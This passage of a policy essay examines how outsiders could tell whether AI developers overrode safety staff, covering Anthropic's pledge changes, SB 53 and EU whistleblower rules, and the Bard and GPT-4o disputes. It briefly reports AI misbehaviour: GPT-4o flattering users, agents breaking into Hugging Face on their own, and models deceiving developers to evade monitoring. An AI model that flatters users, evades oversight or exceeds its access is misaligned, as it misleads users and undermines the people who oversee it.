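Stelling and colleagues based the percentages on whether a commitment appeared in the text, not on how good it was. They acknowledge that scoring involved judgment and that companies may act differently from what their documents describe. A company with a thin framework might still listen well to its testers. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite and OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, so the ranking may have changed.

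### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment was never quite absolute in practice, and by May 2025 the policy said that if a model needed stricter safeguards than Anthropic could provide immediately, the company would reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level until those safeguards were ready.

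Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the new position as a refusal to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. The current text is more complicated. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model capable enough to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically:

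- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it believed it had lost its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety. It would then wait until its own protections were at least as good.

Outside those situations, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to.

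Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might not be able to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the point of the policy.

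In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the pledge. But he argues that people had relied on the promise in important decisions, and that withdrawing it makes future promises harder to believe, including those of other developers. Both points seem right. Withdrawing a pledge honestly is much better than breaking it in secret, but someone who joined Anthropic because of the pledge has still lost what they were promised.

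The change also affects the objections safety researchers can make. Under the old policy, they could object that the company lacked a safeguard its own rules required. An executive who launched anyway would have had to dispute a fairly specific claim, and outsiders could have compared the launch with the published rule. Under the new policy, researchers will more often have to argue that the case for going ahead is weak, and an executive can disagree with that judgment without breaking a rule. In return, outsiders get a fuller explanation, because Anthropic must now publish its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. It must also review decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports and say whether those decisions still appear reasonable.

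Anthropic could drop the comment round too by changing its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions in under three years, five of them since February. Zvi concludes that because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, the policy ultimately depends on trust in the company.

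Anthropic does at least make its revisions easy to follow. It publishes old versions, some with the changes marked, and explains what it altered. Even small edits can matter. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, the company amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that the risks in question did not depend much on such thefts. Anthropic also keeps a public record of the safety goals in its separate roadmap, though these are explicitly non-binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal to find weaknesses in Anthropic's own safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do, along with its January 2027 deadline and the date in October 2026 when the company declared it met.

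The July 2026 revision made a less conspicuous change that matters more for finding objections. Until then, Anthropic had to share the unredacted Risk Report with all staff who held regular security clearance. Now it has to share it with at least 200 employees and give the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive for a growing company to circulate so widely. That is plausible, but the policy also relies on employees to complain if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full report.

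Anthropic has since paused although no pledge required it to. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular safety risk. It is therefore evidence that Anthropic will accept some costly delays, but it doesn't show whether any staff had asked for one.

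### When OpenAI admitted that testers had doubts

OpenAI has published one account that comes close to describing an override. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published a long explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

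According to that account, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. It considered holding back the update because of the testers' subjective impressions, but launched it because the user data were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

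Measured against the four facts, the account falls short in an instructive way:

1. **A safety objection.** OpenAI doesn't establish that there was one. The testers had a worry, and several of them were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody is on record as saying that the update should wait.
2. **A competent, informed objector.** The testers were experts who had used the model, which counts for a lot. It is less clear that assessing risk, as opposed to general quality, was part of their job.
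3. **A decision-maker who knew.** OpenAI describes weighing the testers' impressions against the data, so whoever decided must have known about them. The company does not say who that was.
4. **A release with the objection unresolved.** The update went out without a fix for what the testers had noticed.

The last two are usually the hardest for an outsider to discover, and here OpenAI volunteered them. Its account does not quote any objection to the release, but does not rule one out. If a tester whose job included assessing risk had written "please don't ship this until we know what is wrong", the episode would have been an override.

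OpenAI had good reasons to publish. Users had already filled social media with examples of absurd flattery, so the company could not hide the failure. In its first explanation, on 29 April, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. It gave the fuller version after the public had seen the problem, much like the managers in Kwon's model who explain themselves once bad news is out. The admission was also fairly comfortable, because OpenAI had already reversed the update and trusting users' ratings over a hunch is an understandable mistake.

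The account may still be sincere. OpenAI also promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch and to give more weight to testers' impressions, which would be odd promises for a company interested only in its image. But outsiders would probably never have heard about the testers if users had enjoyed the flattery and nobody had complained.

Companies sometimes disclose lapses that nobody had noticed. In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. Reporting such lapses is a good habit and probably makes larger admissions easier, but it doesn't show that a company would admit to releasing a model over a researcher's written protest.

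### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a safety report with it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes the promises this appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It had made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

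On 2 April a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published the report. It also would not say whether it had given the model to British or American government evaluators. Tulsee Doshi, one of its product leaders, told TechCrunch that the company regarded the release as experimental and would publish a model card when it made the model generally available.

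Google published a six-page model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. Critics found it thin, and Google later added more detail. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitment, which Google denied. The promises were voluntary, so breaking them carried no fine. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing it.

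The missing report does not show that Google overrode objections from its staff. They may have finished their tests, found nothing alarming and been slow to write them up. Someone may also have disputed the results, or the launch date may have left too little time for the report. Outsiders can't tell these possibilities apart. They could notice that the report was missing because Google had promised a particular kind of document at a particular moment. No developer has promised an account of staff objections, so outsiders can't notice a missing one in the same way.

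### What the law makes developers publish

California has since made part of that promise a legal requirement. The law, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

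SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day they deploy it. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how outside evaluators were involved and the other steps taken under the company's framework. A company that repeated Google's three-week delay today would have trouble defending it by calling the release experimental. SB 53 exempts models shared mainly so that others can develop or evaluate them, but that exemption would fit poorly with a product offered to the general public.

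California's SB 53 does not require developers to publish internal dissent. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but not whether their own evaluators agreed with the release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

Under the redaction rules, a developer that cuts something from a required document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. These rules cover an objection only if it was in the document and then removed, so they don't apply to one that was never included.

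New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but requires a more detailed framework and faster reports of serious incidents. It does not appear to add a duty to disclose dissent.

The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring disclosure of internal disagreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, but Meta has declined. Before placing one of the most powerful models on the European market, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. An honest account might well mention a serious internal dispute, but the code does not specifically require signatories to report one. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication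 is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The code also counts two things as signs of a healthy company. Staff can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys find that they are comfortable raising concerns. If developers published these survey results, they would help outsiders interpret a low number of objections.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise only to "consider feedback as appropriate" rather than to record every objection. It requires them to comply with their own frameworks, so they could face a penalty for breaking the more specific promise. Anthropic, however, addresses legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a failure to collect staff comments under its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate SB 53.

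### When a false statement breaks the law

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks either. AGORA's copy of the law contains an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

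Suppose a biosecurity tester objects in writing that a model's safeguards would not stop someone from building a weapon, and the company launches anyway. If the company doesn't mention her objection, it has made no statement about it that could be false. If it writes "we completed our safety review before launch", that may be true. If it writes "our safety team agreed that the model was ready", it has probably broken the law, provided a court considers her objection material. A statement like "we consulted experts across the company" is harder to judge, because it is literally accurate but may mislead readers into thinking the experts approved.

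The statement must also be about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim that every tester was happy with the sycophantic GPT-4o would probably fall outside this part of the law, although other laws against deception might apply.

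The exception applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable to make. Suppose a chief executive announces that no member of the safety staff asked for a delay, and sincerely believes it because the tester's memo never got past her manager. He spoke in good faith, but whether he was reasonable depends on what he did to find out. His defence looks weak if the company had collected written objections and he hadn't read them, but better if it had never collected any and he asked a few senior people. The exception could therefore reward a company for not collecting objections, though a court might decide that it is unreasonable to make such a specific claim without checking properly.

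Some exception is sensible, because risk assessments are uncertain and without protection for honest mistakes lawyers would advise developers to say as little as possible. But the exception was also a concession. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped mandatory independent audits, made the risk assessments for internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the law, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

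Only the state's attorney general can sue for that penalty. To prove that a company lied about its safety staff, the attorney general would first have to learn what those staff had told the company, most likely from an employee.

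## Reporting channels and legal protection for employees

An employee who tells outsiders that her company overrode a safety objection may lose her job for it. California's SB 53 may protect her, depending on her role, what she reports and whom she tells. It builds on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects employees in all industries who report a violation of the law to the government or to someone above them at work.

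### Who may report what

Every employee can report that her company has broken the law. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, this includes breaches of SB 53 itself. An accountant at a large developer could report that the company ignored its published safety framework, misled the public about it, or left required results out of a transparency report. She wouldn't have to show that anyone was in danger.

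When a company has broken no law, SB 53 protects only covered employees who report a danger, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. LawAI expects most people who work on AI safety to qualify, but the definition is vague. A court may have to decide whether it extends to anyone who works on information security or covers only the team that handles catastrophic risks.

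The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53's ban on false statements uses the same threshold. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

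Under these limits, a model certain to injure 40 people in one incident falls below the threshold, while one with a small chance of killing thousands may exceed it. The law doesn't say how likely a risk must be to count as "material". Hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not count either. LawAI also points out that the law doesn't cover the risk of a cyberattack directed by a person, however large the attack. A tester who thought GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were too weak against human hackers would therefore have been worried about a danger that SB 53 doesn't list.

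The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to the kind of incident the law is meant to cover, because the agents acted on their own. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw that break-in and warned a government body. They consider it unclear whether existing law would have protected her. Under SB 53, she would have needed good grounds to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, which is a high standard for someone who has noticed a flaw in a test environment.

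Contractors get no protection unless a court treats them as employees. LawAI thinks those who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are employees. Developers often hire contractors for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, so some of the people who know a model's flaws best are unprotected. Outside evaluators are also unprotected, because legislators cut their protections from the bill at the last minute, as Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. A developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop evaluators from taking an ignored warning to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board.

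### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It bars all of them from retaliating against whistleblowers, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and OpenAI as the only large developer. That list is almost certainly too short now. It left out any company whose computing figures were not public, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish them. Anthropic's compliance framework suggests the company considers itself covered. Google and Meta easily exceed the revenue threshold, so only their computing figures could be in doubt. An employee at a company that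 keeps its figure secret might have to find it out before she knows whether SB 53 protects her.

### What happens to an internal report

A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish her for reporting or use a contract to prevent her from doing so. It must also tell covered employees about these rights, by posting a notice in the workplace or by writing to them once a year.

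If an employee uses the anonymous internal channel, the company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done in response, so the channel has to let the company reply to someone it can't identify. At least once a quarter, the company must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If the employee has accused one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share her report with that person.

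The company doesn't have to delay a release while it investigates. If the launch is on 24 January, the directors might not read her report until two months later. The channel does leave a dated record that the company's leaders received her concern, which would help to show later that they knew of an objection. But if they receive the report only after the launch, the record can't prove that they knew of the objection when they approved the release.

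SB 53 requires the reporting process to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word. LawAI notes that a company could put the process under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a complaint. Anonymity may also offer little protection. If only four people saw a test result, the company can probably guess who reported it, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying to find out.

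An employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith", meaning sincerely, that her information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. But the ban on retaliation applies only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it, meaning that her evidence would also lead a sensible person to the same belief. Someone who sincerely misreads a test result may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies her and fires her.

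Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law, unlike standard whistleblower law, demands more than good faith. LawAI regards the law's standard, reasonable cause, as fairly favorable to whistleblowers and says that California already used it. LawAI seems right about this, since an employee's belief can be mistaken as long as it is reasonable. Luskin's complaint about the thresholds is stronger, because an employee can much more easily have reasonable cause to believe that a company skipped a test than that more than 50 people could die as a result.

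### The case of a biosecurity lead

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model on 1 March. Its biosecurity lead has had two weeks to find out whether the model could help someone with little training grow a dangerous virus. Her team has asked the model written questions, but has not watched anyone try to follow its answers in a laboratory. On 20 February she writes to the chief executive that the tests are inadequate and the release should wait six weeks. He reads the memo, replies that the previous model passed a fuller set of tests, and launches on schedule.

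This is an override, because all four facts are present. But he probably hasn't broken the law, because SB 53 doesn't forbid a developer from overruling its safety staff. To be protected, she has to report something other than the override.

She is almost certainly a covered employee, so she could report a catastrophic danger. But her complaint in the memo is that nobody at the company knows whether the model is dangerous. She could argue that releasing a capable model without knowing is itself dangerous, and a court might agree, particularly if the early results were worrying, but she would risk her job if the court disagreed. SB 53 might not even protect the memo, since a report to a superior has to meet the same test as a report to the Attorney General.

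Her position improves if a tester has already got the model to explain a difficult step in growing the virus that normally takes an expert. She can then point to a specific danger, provided that the same information isn't publicly available in a similar form, for example in a published paper. (The law excludes such information from the definition of catastrophic risk.)

A breach of the developer's published framework would help her most. Suppose the framework requires a laboratory trial before the release of any model that scores above a certain level, this model scored above it, and the developer held no trial. SB 53 forbids a developer from failing to comply with its own framework. She can report that failure without estimating how many people might die, and so can a software engineer who noticed that the trial never took place. If the developer's transparency report implied that it had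 followed the framework, she could also report a misleading statement.

If a company's framework says only that it "may conduct laboratory trials as appropriate", an employee has no breach to report if it skips them. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks therefore leaves employees with less they can safely report.

Whom she tells matters as much as what she reports. The table shows her position under SB 53 alone:

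| Recipient | She can show only that the tests were inadequate | She has evidence of a specific catastrophic danger | The company broke its published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Doubtful | Protected | Protected |
| The board | Doubtful | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| A journalist | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |
| The public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

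The law probably protects an employee who reports to the board. It doesn't mention directors among the people she may tell, but they arguably have authority over her because they oversee the chief executive. It would be safer to use the internal channel and let the company pass her report on to the board, though that could take up to three months.

Luskin describes SB 53 as protecting covered employees who "warn the public", but AGORA's copy of the text lists only authorities and people inside the company as recipients of protected reports. LawAI concludes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. If the biosecurity lead speaks to a newspaper, she may still have other arguments. Luskin notes that California courts already allow employees to sue over dismissals that violate public policy. But she would have to make that case without SB 53's rules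 on evidence, and the company could probably enforce her confidentiality agreement.

SB 53 may not protect reports to members of Congress. It protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, and both LawAI and Luskin question whether the term includes them. Section 1102.5 also protects testimony about a breach of the law to a public body holding an inquiry. If a congressional committee counts as such a body, the biosecurity lead could safely tell it about the missing laboratory trial. She would have less protection if she testified only that the chief executive had overruled her.

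### What the protection is worth

If a company fires an employee after she makes a protected report, she can sue. She has to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard helps her because an employer can nearly always find some other complaint about an employee. While the case continues, the court can order the company to temporarily stop retaliating, and it must consider whether refusing to do so would discourage her colleagues from speaking. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

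The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's publication rules. Any real deterrent must come from lawsuits by employees, but the law could be clearer about remedies. LawAI says an employee could win damages, but Luskin complains that SB 53 doesn't spell out compensation, back pay or punitive damages, and expects long disputes over what a successful employee can claim.

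SB 53 also lets companies require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator rather than a court decides the dispute. An employee can still win fair compensation, but outsiders would probably learn much less than from a public trial.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Companies can also restrict what former employees say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal the company's information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts.

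In 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, refused to sign although he risked losing nearly $2 million. That sum is almost 200 times California's maximum penalty for retaliation. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the clause was mutual.

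Agreements like this also make former employees' silence less informative to outsiders. If ten safety researchers leave a company and none of them criticises it, their silence is hardly evidence that they were satisfied if speaking out would have cost each of them most of their savings. Outsiders who don't know about the agreement will wrongly take their silence as mild evidence of satisfaction, so a secret agreement protects the company better than a public one.

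In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover criticism about risk, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

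Some of this has happened. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024, and that October Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement terms would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 has since banned contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and it requires large developers to provide the anonymous internal channel. The law does not include the request about going public, and its text doesn't mention former employees, who are often the most willing to talk.

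Outsiders rarely see the contracts that employees sign, so voluntary changes to them are hard to rely on. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, still cites restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for legislation, though it calls them "alleged". A developer could show whether its own terms are restrictive by publishing its standard exit agreement.

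### What European law would add

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more people than SB 53. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, it extends to family members. In the San Francisco Bay Area, both partners in a couple often work in AI, and without this protection a company could punish one for what the other reported. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

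The directive also protects an employee who goes public after reporting a breach to the authorities, if they have not acted properly within the time allowed, usually three months. She can go public sooner and still be protected if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

The biosecurity lead might be better off under these rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art. Her complaint that the tests were inadequate could therefore count as a report of a legal breach in Europe, while in California it is doubtful that it would count as a report of a danger. Experts could disagree about whether two weeks of written questions fall short of the state of the art, but she would need only reasonable grounds to think they do.

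The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has opened its own whistleblowing channel. Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might use it if they can't find an authority with similar expertise at home. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an employee in San Francisco who used the channel might have no European court to turn to if her employer dismissed her.

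### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill several gaps in SB 53. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May with support from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. They could report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let others steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public.

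That last category fits an override better than anything in SB 53. The biosecurity lead could argue that the chief executive's decision to launch was a failure to respond to a danger she had identified. She would still have to show that the danger was described as "substantial and specific", so a complaint about missing tests might fall short here too. But the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

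The remedies are also stronger. According to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee could complain to the Department of Labor, then sue in federal court if the department didn't act. An employee who won could get her job back with double back pay. No contract could take these rights away, and companies couldn't force such disputes into arbitration. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting, although rewards appeared to make a large difference in the healthcare fraud cases studied by Dyck, Morse and Zingales.

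Congress had not passed the bill as of 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the protections' best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. The defence bill was still unfinished at the start of December, and Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were also pressing to add chip export controls to it. If the protections don't pass in either bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

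Another federal proposal could weaken the protection Californians already have. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a House package from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But according to a summary Trahan published on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand.

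A federal law could weaken protection for whistleblowers even if it left SB 53's employment provisions alone. In the invented case, the biosecurity lead's best protection came from the company's duty under state law to follow its own framework. If a federal law removed that duty, she might still have the right to report breaches of SB 53, but the company's failure to follow its framework would no longer be one. A federal duty to follow a published plan would solve this only if employees could safely report breaches of it.

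### Whether employees trust the authorities

Legal protection is of little use if employees don't know about it or expect no one to act on their reports. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at leading AI developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns. Every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

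Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, which matters a lot for a result of 100%. If ten randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 26% of their colleagues could still disagree, because ten random picks would miss a group that size about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). With a hundred respondents, the 26% drops to 3%. The respondents also may not have been a random sample, since people who distrust the authorities might be more likely to answer a whistleblower group's questions. Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey.

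When the article appeared, California's government had little AI expertise, and the Attorney General's office had only announced that it was hiring an expert. An employee with a technical worry about a virus test could reasonably doubt that anyone there would understand it.

The survey result also concerns only trust in government. Outsiders would learn more about overrides from employees' views of their own company's channel, such as whether they know it exists, would use it or think the company would identify them. The anonymous staff surveys mentioned in the EU's code of practice could include these questions. A lack of reports would be mildly reassuring if 90% of safety staff trusted the channel, but would mean almost nothing if only 10% did.

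### Why a report may never become public

If the biosecurity lead sends the Attorney General a protected report, SB 53 exempts it from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist could not use that law to get a copy. The legislature reasoned that such reports may contain information that threatens public safety. That concern is sensible for a memo explaining how to get past a model's safeguards against bioweapons. Confidentiality may also encourage nervous employees to come forward, although LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't guarantee it to those who report to the Attorney General.

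From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on what covered employees have reported. The information must be anonymised and combined, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or an employee's confidentiality. If the yearly report records six warnings about dangerous releases, outsiders will know that at least one covered employee was worried, but they may not be able to tell which company was involved, whether the warnings concerned the same release, or whether an executive had overruled anyone.

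The Attorney General may also pass an individual report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Legislators could then hold a hearing, but they might keep the report confidential, and SB 53 does not require them to make its contents public.

The substance of an employee's report is most likely to become public through a lawsuit. If the biosecurity lead reports that the company broke its framework, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the complaint would normally be public. If she reports a danger without a breach, LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, so the office could believe her and still have no obvious case. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI shows that the present Attorney General is willing to sue a leading developer,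 but he could not sue one just for overruling its biosecurity lead, because that is not a legal violation.

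## What employees have revealed so far

Since 2023, employees have told reporters or courts about several disputes over the safety of AI products. Five of these disputes are documented well enough to check against the four facts needed to establish an override. Google's launch of its chatbot Bard comes closest to meeting all four, but one of them is disputed.

### Google's reviewers and Bard

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products recommended blocking the release of Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. The New York Times revealed the recommendation in April, in an article that also ran in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose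 speed over caution*.

Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Jen Gennai, who directed the reviewers' group, had removed the recommendation from their document and played down Bard's risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document.

Later that month, Bloomberg published its own investigation, which Insurance Journal ran as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One tester found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, another employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people saw the note. Other employees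 thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals.

Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had passed the edited analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled her team, which implies that she made the decision. If she did, this was an override. If the senior leaders made it, they may have read an analysis that no longer contained the recommendation. They would have known about the risks, and probably that many staff disliked Bard, but perhaps not that its two assigned reviewers wanted to stop the launch. An outsider would need the version of the document that the leaders received to settle this.

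Under the rule Gennai described in her defence, reviewers may list risks but may not write "don't launch", so the company will have no record of an objection to any launch, however strongly the reviewers feel. There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to leaders who can also weigh the benefits, but Google could have done that and still shown them the recommendation.

The Times reported a similar dispute at Microsoft. About nine months before the company launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, ethicists and other employees warned in writing that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft says it made the chatbot more accurate in the meantime by linking it to search results. Given the gap, an outsider can't assume either that the objections were still unresolved at launch or that Microsoft had resolved them.

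### A week to test GPT-4o

In a July 2024 Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, three unnamed people said that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date for GPT-4o. Testers squeezed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

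A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a more favourable account, also anonymously. He said a week had been enough to complete them but conceded that the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future.

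Outsiders can be fairly confident that the tests took one week and that this was uncomfortably short, because the critics and the defender agree on both points. But the employees expected the model to pass, and nobody told the Post that a tester had asked OpenAI to delay the launch. The employees may have complained about a badly run process without thinking the release unsafe. On this evidence, OpenAI shortened the test period but did not override an objection to the release, though even one email asking for two more weeks could change that conclusion.

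### Devin Kim's allegations against xAI

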